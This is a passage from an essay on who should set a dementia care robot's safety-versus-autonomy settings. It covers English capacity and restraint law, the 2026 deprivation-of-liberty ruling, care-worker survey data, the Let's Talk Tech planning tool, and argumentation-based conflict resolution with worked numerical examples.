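Being a daughter gives her no general legal power to decide. In England and Wales she can acquire one if her mother makes a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare while she still has capacity, and someone registers it. Otherwise the Court of Protection, which handles decisions for people without capacity, can appoint a deputy. Under the Act, a single decision by the court is preferable to appointing a deputy, and a deputy's powers should be as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable.

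An attorney has a better claim than other relatives because the resident chose her. The resident can also attach conditions, for instance that no machine may ever physically stop her from moving around. But being appointed doesn't change the attorney's own interests. She may be a tired daughter, and the resident may have been thinking of hospital treatment when she signed the form, years before anyone mentioned a robot. The law therefore requires an attorney to follow the Act's principles and decide in the resident's best interests.

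For the blocked doorway there are stricter conditions. Under the Act, someone restrains a person by using or threatening force to make her do something she resists, or by restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. Blocking her way fits the second part of this definition even if she stands there quietly. An attorney may restrain her, or authorise someone else to, only if all of these hold:

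1. She lacks capacity in the matter, or the attorney reasonably believes that she does.
2. The attorney reasonably believes that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her.
3. The restraint is proportionate to how likely she is to suffer harm and how serious that harm would be.

Only harm to the resident can justify the restraint, not her daughter's lost sleep. The likelihood and seriousness of the harm both matter. A small chance of a bruise would almost certainly not justify blocking her way, but a likely fall down a steep staircase might, for as long as she was near the stairs.

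Carers without a power of attorney can rely on a separate protection, which imposes similar conditions on restraint. It covers a carer who takes reasonable steps to establish whether the person with dementia has capacity and, when acting, reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. A robot isn't a person in law, so only the carer can hold that belief. If the robot acts at three in the morning while the carer is asleep, it is unclear whether what she believed when she moved the slider three weeks earlier would be enough.

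### Care staff

Many focus-group participants trusted professionals more than family on medical matters. In the story, Louis's daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks so that he would use his frame. Participants largely thought the daughters-in-law should have consulted medical staff first. One worry was that he might walk about with no support at all. The woman in the night-time case faces the same risk if she comes to dislike anything connected with her frame. Staff have seen many falls and, unlike some relatives, don't stand to inherit from the person.

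They have interests of their own, however, and their profession affects what they regard as respectful. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, questioned 22 Korean care workers and 25 nurses and other medical workers. One dilemma concerned Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can watch him but doesn't want it watching while he undresses. The groups gave these average scores, apparently on a seven-point scale on which a higher score means more agreement:

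| Statement | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Observing him is proper care | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| Filming him is proper care | 5.23 | 3.96 |
| Older adults or their families should be able to change the settings | 4.86 | 5.08 |
| The robot should stop filming at once if he tells it to | 3.82 | 5.28 |

The last row matters most here. Both groups supported adjustable settings, but the care workers were significantly less willing to let an older man stop the filming immediately. Kim and colleagues suggest that care workers see observation as part of their job, like keeping records. In another dilemma, Mr K refuses a lunchtime medicine that makes him sleepy. Neither group wanted the robot to give up immediately, and many thought it should offer the medicine at least three times.

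No older people took part, and the question about settings treats them and their families as one party. The researchers assumed that an older person and their family have the same goals, so they set aside shared decision-making and, with it, the disagreements a family would need help with. The article mentions the researcher Berridge's warning that patriarchal decision-making can pressure older people into accepting monitoring. The scores are useful evidence that staff disagree about when a robot should obey, but they can't establish who should have the final say.

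The usual answer to staff who put their own routine first is a rule that excludes convenience as a reason for their decisions. For example, US federal rules for nursing homes that participate in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, give residents the right to be free of physical restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that the resident's medical symptoms don't require. If a restraint is justified, the home must use the least restrictive alternative for the least time and document its continuing review of whether the resident still needs it.

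Under federal guidance for inspectors, a relative or legal representative can't authorise a restraint that the resident's symptoms don't call for, and falls don't count as a medical symptom that warrants a physical restraint. An alarm can also be a restraint if a resident is afraid to move in case she sets it off. A robot that blocked the woman's way every night to prevent falls would be very hard to defend in such a home, and even its reminders could be a problem if they frightened her into staying in bed. These rules don't cover a private house, where no inspector would protect her.

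### The manufacturer

The company that built the robot knows better than anyone what each setting does, and it can treat every resident consistently. Some writers would also hold the company responsible for harm. Kubota and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which people blame a human who had little control over what an automated system did. A daughter who moved a slider slightly, without knowing that the robot would now block the doorway, could easily be blamed in this way. If the manufacturer is responsible for the harm instead, it seems fair to give it a say in the choice of setting.

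The manufacturer has never met the resident and has a commercial interest in how she uses the robot. Kubota and colleagues warn of dark patterns, designs that trick people into doing things they don't want to do. A company could make its robot cute and agreeable so that someone with dementia shares private information or buys more of its products, and could make the robot hard to switch off. A company that fears lawsuits might also choose a very protective setting, since an injury such as a broken hip is easier to prove in court than the harm from unwanted supervision.

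Kim and colleagues' robot, Dori, is an example of designers making the choice with good intentions. Because Dori would take over part of the care workers' job, the team based its ethical settings on the care workers' judgments. After three refusals, Dori stops offering the medicine and sends a record to the family and medical staff. A resident who agreed with the medical staff, or with neither group, would get the same robot. For the bathroom, the team looked for a technical way to avoid the disagreement. The robot calculates the user's joint movements from the camera images and doesn't process images of the body. This reduces the intrusion, but no one asks Mr A whether he now finds it acceptable.

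Jenkins and Draper describe a difficulty for designers. An adjustable robot can suit more people than one without adjustments, but a domineering carer can take control of it. The manufacturer can help by fixing the permitted range, explaining each setting and limiting who can change it. That justifies letting the manufacturer choose the range and a default for the first night, but not the setting within that range for a particular person.

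### A court or regulator

A court doesn't stand to inherit from the person with dementia or have to care for her at night, and its decision can bind everyone else. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives someone whose carers deprive her of her liberty the right to have a court decide speedily whether that is lawful. This right depends on what counts as a deprivation of liberty, which the UK Supreme Court changed in 2026.

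Under the UK Supreme Court's 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, the "acid test" for deprivation of liberty was whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It made no difference whether she was content, whether she lived in an ordinary home, or whether her carers meant well. Lawyers also generally took the decision to mean that a person who lacked capacity to decide about her living arrangements couldn't validly consent to them.

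On 2 June 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled it in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Under the judgment, courts must consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions. The purpose of the restrictions, the normality of the setting and whether the person complies or objects can all be relevant. In difficult cases, it is useful to compare the situation with imprisonment in a cell. Someone without legal capacity may also give valid consent if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer that she consents.

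The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) confirms that the change applies immediately throughout the United Kingdom. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door in a care home, leaves only with staff and calls the home "my place". The old test would have treated her as deprived of her liberty almost automatically, but her contentment now counts.

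The woman in the night-time case protests when the robot blocks her way, and her protest is also relevant. But she is in her own home, the purpose is to protect her, and the obstruction might last ten minutes, so a court would probably call it a restriction on her movement rather than a deprivation of liberty. If the robot kept her in the bedroom from ten at night until seven in the morning while she pushed at it and shouted, her situation would be much closer to being held in a cell.

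An early ruling suggests that courts may accept quite extensive restrictions. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism whose carers supervised him continuously, limited his access to the community and physically redirected him when necessary. The judge held that the restrictions did not deprive him of his liberty because they were protective, fairly normal for someone with his needs, and meant to help him take part in daily life. His preferences didn't count as valid consent because the evidence didn't show that he understood his living arrangements well enough. The ruling is only a rough guide to machines, since his carers could adjust their response to how he reacted, and a robot in a doorway does this far less well.

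Valid consent in this sense doesn't settle who may choose the robot's setting. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, stresses in the *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* that such consent doesn't count as consent to care or treatment. A care home therefore can't take a resident's smile as agreement to the robot. The Commission still expects providers to act in a person's best interests whether or not they deprive her of her liberty, so the Mental Capacity Act's conditions for restraint also apply to a ten-minute obstruction.

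The woman in the night-time case may lose an independent check. Fewer arrangements now need formal authorisation, and the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports that disability charities reacted with alarm. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* lists fluctuating capacity and objection among the matters that need further guidance, and her case involves both. There is still little case law, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) covered the first reported case from Northern Ireland only at the end of October.

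England's system for authorising deprivations of liberty has already shown why courts and officials can't choose every setting. Solicitors Journal reports that applications rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 a year later. By 2022–23, councils were receiving around 300,000 a year and had a backlog of more than 120,000, although the law allowed them 21 days to decide each one. A resident's dementia could progress through several stages before anyone ruled on her robot's setting. A regulator can instead set limits for all robots in advance, and a court can decide the few serious cases in which a resident's liberty is at stake or the people around her can't agree.

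### Whether a surrogate can approve a standing setting

Choosing a standing setting means deciding in advance how the robot will act on hundreds of future nights. Surrogates already approve care plans that work this way, such as having staff check on someone every two hours. Without standing approval, the robot would have to wait for somebody to answer the telephone before acting, and the person could fall in the meantime.

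In England and Wales, an attorney's authority covers a welfare decision only when the resident lacks capacity to make it, or when the attorney reasonably believes that she does. On a lucid night she can decide for herself to walk to the kitchen, and a setting her daughter approved last month doesn't override that decision. Restraint is even harder to approve in advance, because the daughter can't know when she picks the setting whether it will be necessary and proportionate. That depends on whether the floor is wet, how steadily the resident is walking and whether something gentler would work.

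English law allows standing authorisation for confinement in care homes and hospitals, for up to a year at a time. A public body grants it after independent assessments, and an attorney can't grant it alone. Confining someone in their own home requires an order from the Court of Protection. This suggests that the more a robot's setting restricts someone, the less a surrogate should be able to approve it alone and in advance.

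On that principle, the daughter could approve reminders as a standing setting if they fit what she knows of her mother, and her mother could still refuse them on a lucid day. She could probably approve the call as well, although it needs a better reason than reminders do because it exposes her mother's night-time movements. A person should decide at the time whether the robot may block the doorway. The robot can call the daughter for that decision, so that she can listen to her mother, speak to her and judge whether she understands the danger. If nobody answers, the robot can light the way, bring the frame and try the next person on the list, but it should leave the doorway clear.

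## Resolving disputes and revising the setting as dementia progresses

An ethics setting can become wrong as dementia progresses, even if no one changes it. Spoken reminders can help someone with early dementia, but Kubota and colleagues report that these reminders don't work in the late stage, when physical cues or non-speech sounds suit people better. Suppose that two years ago a daughter chose spoken reminders for her mother, the woman who walks at night without her frame. If her mother no longer understands them, the robot is in effect leaving her alone. Her mother's wishes may also have changed, and other relatives may never have agreed with the setting.

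### Trying, reviewing and challenging a setting

A family or care home could follow the five steps below. Some parts come from published guidance or research proposals, and the rest is inference from how a setting can go wrong.

1. Record who chose the setting, whom they consulted, what the resident said and why they chose it. "She fell twice in May" is a reason that someone can check later, whereas "for safety" is not. Kropf's published requirement that decision-makers justify their choices supports recording the reasons. The other entries are an inference.
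2. Try the setting for a fixed period. Draper and Sorell proposed a trial with the robot, perhaps followed by one without it. It is an inference that the setting should expire unless someone renews it, and so is the length. A month would probably include both good and bad nights.
3. Watch for distress and resistance, which Kubota and colleagues treat as ways of withdrawing consent. People should do the watching, because the same researchers report that some face-analysis software is much less accurate for people with dementia than for other older adults. What to write down is an inference: she pushes the robot, avoids a room or stays in bed.
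4. Review the setting on set dates and after certain events. The UN disability convention requires regular, independent review of measures that support people in making decisions. Applying this to a robot is an inference, as is the list of events: a fall, a hospital stay, a new medicine, a change of carer, a software update or several refusals in a row.
5. Let the resident challenge the setting, or let an advocate do it for her. An advocate here is someone who speaks for her and had no part in the choice. This step is mostly an inference, although people can already go to court over a deprivation of liberty.

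When someone challenges a setting, there needs to be a rule for which setting applies until the dispute is resolved. Otherwise, the person who chose the current setting can keep it in place by delaying. The less restrictive of the disputed settings could apply until someone other than that person decides, unless serious harm is likely in the meantime. The resident also shouldn't have to put her challenge into words. If she pushes at the robot three nights in a row, that should be enough to start a review.

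### Agreeing while the resident still has capacity

Families can avoid some disputes by starting the record early. Let's Talk Tech is a web application that a person with mild dementia and a care partner, usually a spouse, complete together without professional help. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, modelled it on tools people use to plan their future medical care. They cite earlier research in which adult children underestimated how well their parents could understand monitoring technology, and most expected to involve their parents very little in decisions about it.

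The application covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and companion robots that hold conversations. For each one, the pair learn what it does and what its main benefits and risks are, and talk about how they feel. The person with dementia then records whether she would want it, refuse it or accept it on certain conditions. She can also choose an alternative to the technology. At the end the pair get a summary, which they can edit later.

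In the pilot, Berridge and colleagues invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-three enrolled with their care partners, and 29 pairs finished, completing every part of the application. Of the 24 people with dementia who rated the application, 20 found it helpful or extremely helpful. About half the pairs felt some discomfort, for instance because the person with dementia worried about being a burden, but all of them thought the conversation was worth it.

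The timing of the questions matters a good deal. Two care partners said their partners had already reached the middle stage of dementia, and these people struggled to understand the questions. Others were still well enough that the technology seemed irrelevant to them. Participants from 12 pairs wanted more scenarios about the future, but Berridge and colleagues point out that people are poor at imagining their future selves and that dementia makes this harder. They also found that people with mild dementia could tire after 30 to 35 minutes of questions, which seems a sensible limit for a review meeting too.

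The evidence that the tool works is still preliminary. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) compared answers before and after the session. Both groups reported understanding the technologies better, and care partners felt better prepared to make decisions. But the pilot had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of taking part in a study.

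A randomised trial should help with that. The University of Washington's *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* will assign 60 pairs to the tool and 60 to usual care, then survey them after two weeks and three months, according to its registry entry. The trial was still enrolling in early 2026 and doesn't appear to have published results. Its main outcomes are how prepared care partners feel and how conflicted they are about decisions. Even if the tool improves both, the trial won't show whether a daughter follows her mother's choices three years later.

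The written summary may be the most useful part for later disputes. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that participants wanted to share it with others to prevent family conflict. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner et al., 2025) reports that 10 of 15 care partners wanted to share it with relatives and about half with clinicians. Thirty of the 32 clinicians surveyed wanted to receive such summaries.

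All but one of the care partners in the tool's pilot were spouses, so the results may not apply to the woman in the night-time case and her daughter. The tool also covers whether someone wants a companion robot, but not how the robot should act when safety and autonomy conflict. A family could add a question such as "If you get up at night without your frame, should the robot ring your daughter?"

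### Giving each argument a strength

Suppose the mother answers no and the daughter wants the alerts anyway. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes software for such conflicts. It uses gradual argumentation, in which reasons have degrees of strength.

The software treats each option, such as "alert" or "no alert", as an argument. People's reasons and the robot's observations are further arguments, which can support an option, attack it, or support or attack each other. Every argument has a starting strength b between 0 and 1. The software adds up the final strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers, which gives a total E. The argument's own final strength is then:

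- b + (1 − b) × E² ÷ (1 + E²) if E is above zero
- b − b × E² ÷ (1 + E²) if E is zero or below.

Support therefore moves an argument towards 1 and attack moves it towards 0. The robot picks the option with the highest final strength.

In the night-time case, both options and both arguments start at 0.5. The mother argues that she doesn't want anyone told when she gets up, and the daughter argues that she could prevent a fall. Each argument supports one option and attacks the other, so E is zero for both options and they tie.

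The mother then adds that the telephone wakes her grandson. For the alert, E is now 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. E² ÷ (1 + E²) is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the alert falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. "No alert" rises to 0.6, and the robot stays silent.

Next, the robot sees her grab the wall, which supports another argument, that she is at risk of falling. The observation and the argument both start at 0.5, so the support raises the fall-risk argument to 0.6. E for the alert becomes 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the alert wins by 0.505 to 0.495.

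| Arguments | Alert | No alert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each, all starting at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Tie |
| The mother adds a second reason | 0.400 | 0.600 | No alert |
| The robot then detects a risk of falling | 0.505 | 0.495 | Alert |
| One each, but the daughter's starts at 0.8 | 0.541 | 0.459 | Alert |
| One each, but the mother's starts at 0.8 | 0.459 | 0.541 | No alert |
| The daughter has three arguments, the mother one | 0.750 | 0.250 | Alert |

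The method has advantages over a single slider because it keeps the reasons visible and lets a new fact change the result at once, without retraining the robot. If the strengths are exactly equal, the robot can ask someone for more information. But Civit and colleagues count any difference as a resolution, so a margin of 0.01 settles the matter as firmly as one of 0.5. A robot for the night-time case should probably refer narrow results to a person too.

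### What the evaluation found

Civit and colleagues studied an example in which a robot gives an older person physical tests and must decide whether to repeat one that went wrong. Some arguments came from sessions with health professionals and older people at a healthcare facility. The researchers then calculated the result for every combination of active and inactive arguments, giving each argument a starting strength of 0.5.

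| Disagreement | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older person wants to repeat, caregiver doesn't | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Same, without the fall-risk arguments | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver wants to repeat, older person doesn't | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Same, without the fall-risk arguments | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The risk of falling dominates these results partly because the researchers counted combinations of observations, and any one of four observations activates the fall-risk argument, making it active in 15 of every 16 combinations. The percentages reflect the structure of the software, not how often a real robot would repeat a test. No older person or caregiver used the software to settle a disagreement, so the evaluation can't show whether people would accept the results or find them fair.

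The woman's bedroom also differs from this example because, in the tests, a risk of falling counts against repeating something, so caution means the robot does less. At night, the same argument would favour the alert. If almost any unsteadiness activated that argument, the robot would repeatedly have a reason to override her refusal.

### How the starting strengths decide the dispute

The fourth and fifth rows of the night-alert table contain the same reasons, but the robot sends the alert in only one of them. The rows differ only in whose argument someone chose to give a starting strength of 0.8. Civit and colleagues note that a caregiver's arguments about health may be better grounded, which might seem to justify unequal strengths, but they warn that this could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of the other person's autonomy. A daughter may well know more than her mother about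 the consequences of a fall, but that doesn't make her the better judge of how much her mother should mind being watched.

Equal starting strengths also favour whoever can list more reasons. In the last row, the daughter could have split a single worry into three: her mother might fall, might break a hip and might end up in hospital. Each would count separately, so she would win easily. Someone with dementia may manage only "no", which counts once at most. Civit and colleagues suggest a safety layer to detect users who manipulate the result, but the daughter may win just because she is more articulate, without trying to manipulate anything.

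An argument's effect also depends on its position. In the researchers' example, arguments directly linked to an option changed its strength by about 0.11 to 0.15, while those further away changed it by about 0.01 or less. Suppose the mother points out that her daughter has moved two hours away and couldn't get there in time to prevent a fall. Even at the maximum strength of 1, this rebuttal only reduces the daughter's argument from 0.5 to 0.25. The formula won't remove the daughter's argument, so someone would have to deactivate it.

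A family could at least check how much the result depends on the starting strengths by running the calculation with different values. When the mother has two reasons that each start at 0.5 and the daughter has one, "no alert" wins as long as the daughter's reason starts below 1. When each has one reason, whichever starts even slightly stronger wins. The family then knows that they disagree about whose reason matters more, which they have to settle among themselves or take to someone with authority.

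### Jiminy and agreement among stakeholders

Jiminy handles disagreement by looking for sets of arguments that are consistent with each other. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a version in which the stakeholders are the users, the manufacturer and the legal system, and each has a software stand-in that contributes rules and claims.

One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal where the family lives. Under the parents' rules, the home should alert them and not the police. The manufacturer also does not want the police called, to protect its customers' privacy, but the legal rules require the home to call them. The teenager could claim a medical purpose, which would stop the legal rule from applying, but the home rejects this argument altogether because it observes that the smoking is recreational.

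That leaves two consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. Jiminy uses a ranking of values to choose between them. Legality ranks first in the example, so the home calls the police under one of the paper's two comparison rules. The other rule eliminates neither set. If the parents' autonomy ranked first instead, the home would tell only the parents under the first rule.

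This method avoids some of the problems with gradual strengths when applied to the night alerts. The daughter gains nothing by stating her worry about safety three times, and a fact that defeats her argument removes it completely. But if the mother's case rests on privacy and the daughter's on safety, the ranking of those two values alone decides the outcome, and small differences in how strongly either of them feels have no effect.

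*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) developed the approach further. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Jiminy first checks whether the relations between the arguments already resolve the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' rules, since their joint knowledge may resolve it. If that also fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

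That order is attractive for families because it puts off deciding whose rules take priority. Suppose the mother's only rule is that nobody should wake her daughter, the daughter's is that somebody must respond to a fall, and a care service has a rule that its night staff respond to falls. Together, these rules could lead the robot to call the night staff. If the mother doesn't want anyone to know she is up, combining the rules won't help, and Jiminy would have to give one person priority.

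In the earlier version, Liao and colleagues assumed that each stakeholder's values stay the same for as long as the system operates, which is a poor assumption for someone with dementia. They also left the ranking of values to be supplied from outside, and noted that a stakeholder who writes rules after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. A daughter who enters her wishes today would have that advantage over a mother who recorded hers years ago.

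### Capacity that varies through the day

Kubota and colleagues point out that many methods for personalising robots also assume that a person's abilities and preferences stay constant. The woman's preferences may change even within a day, if she accepts the night alert every morning and refuses it every evening.

A robot shouldn't test a person's capacity to decide each time she refuses something, or assume she lacks it because it is late. One workable rule, which is an inference and not published guidance, is to apply a refusal for that night only and leave the standing setting unchanged. If she tells the robot at 10 p.m. not to ring anyone, it doesn't ring when she gets up, but it still calls for help if she is on the floor and can't get up. The refusal expires in the morning, when someone asks her about it. She can then change the standing setting if she understands the choice.

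The rule is less safe if she is frightened or heading for the stairs. In either case, the robot could call someone despite her refusal and leave the decision to that person.

Suppose a woman with dementia agrees to her care robot's alerts on 12 of 14 mornings and objects on 13 of 14 evenings. Her evening refusals still matter, even if she lacks capacity when she makes them. Counting her answers would give a nearly even split, which wouldn't help the family much. It would be more useful to find out what upsets her in the evening. She may dislike the robot's voice or worry about disturbing her daughter, and the family could address either without giving up the alerts.

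### One robot for several residents

In a care home, several residents may share a robot and want different settings. The suggestions here are also inferences. Averaging the residents' settings can produce a result that suits none of them. In the night-time case, if the robot is not allowed to block anyone's way, it calls someone when the weight on autonomy is 0.2 and leaves the person alone when the weight is 0.7. If one resident chooses 0.2 and another chooses 0.7, the average is 0.45, and the robot gives both of them a reminder, which neither chose.

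The robot should instead use the setting of the resident whose conduct it is responding to, so it must be able to recognise her. If it can't, it could use the home's default and call staff only if there are signs of danger. When an action affects two people, their settings may not be enough. A spoken reminder in a shared bedroom could wake a roommate who never agreed to it, so the robot might use a light by the frame. Kubota and colleagues mention concerns that PARO, a robotic seal, can overstimulate people with dementia in groups, which is another reason to consider everyone in the room.

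Settings also shouldn't determine whom the robot helps first, because a resident who accepts more risk in order to walk alone hasn't agreed to wait longer for help. Suppose one resident has fallen and has a danger score of 2 and a safety weight of 0.3, while another is only unsteady and has a danger score of 1 and a safety weight of 0.8. Multiplying score by weight gives 0.6 for the fallen resident and 0.8 for the unsteady one, so the robot would wrongly help the unsteady resident first.

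### Signs of a bad setting

Frequent overrides are the easiest sign to find in the robot's records. If the woman cancels the call to her daughter on eight nights out of ten, the setting probably doesn't match what she wants, or the robot is misjudging the danger. Few overrides are only weak evidence that the setting suits her, since she may have forgotten how to cancel or given up trying. This list of signs is an inference from the problems above.

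Restrictions can also increase without any review. A family might move from reminders to alerts after one fall, then to constant monitoring after a bad week, and never go back. Each change may look small compared with the previous setting, so a reviewer should compare the present setting with the original and ask whether the reason for each change still holds.

Unanswered alerts are also a sign that the setting may need revising. Kubota and colleagues note that false alarms can desensitise caregivers, who may then be unprepared for a real emergency. On nights when nobody answers the alerts, the resident gives up her privacy and gets no protection in return. A reminder that no longer changes what she does is a similar sign, though it intrudes less on her privacy.

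In a care home, someone should compare changes to the setting with the staff rota. Suppose the home tightened a resident's setting on nine of ten short-staffed nights but on only two of the other twenty, even though she was no less steady on the short-staffed nights. The home would be tightening the setting because it lacked staff, not because she needed it. It should find more help for those nights and restore her previous setting.
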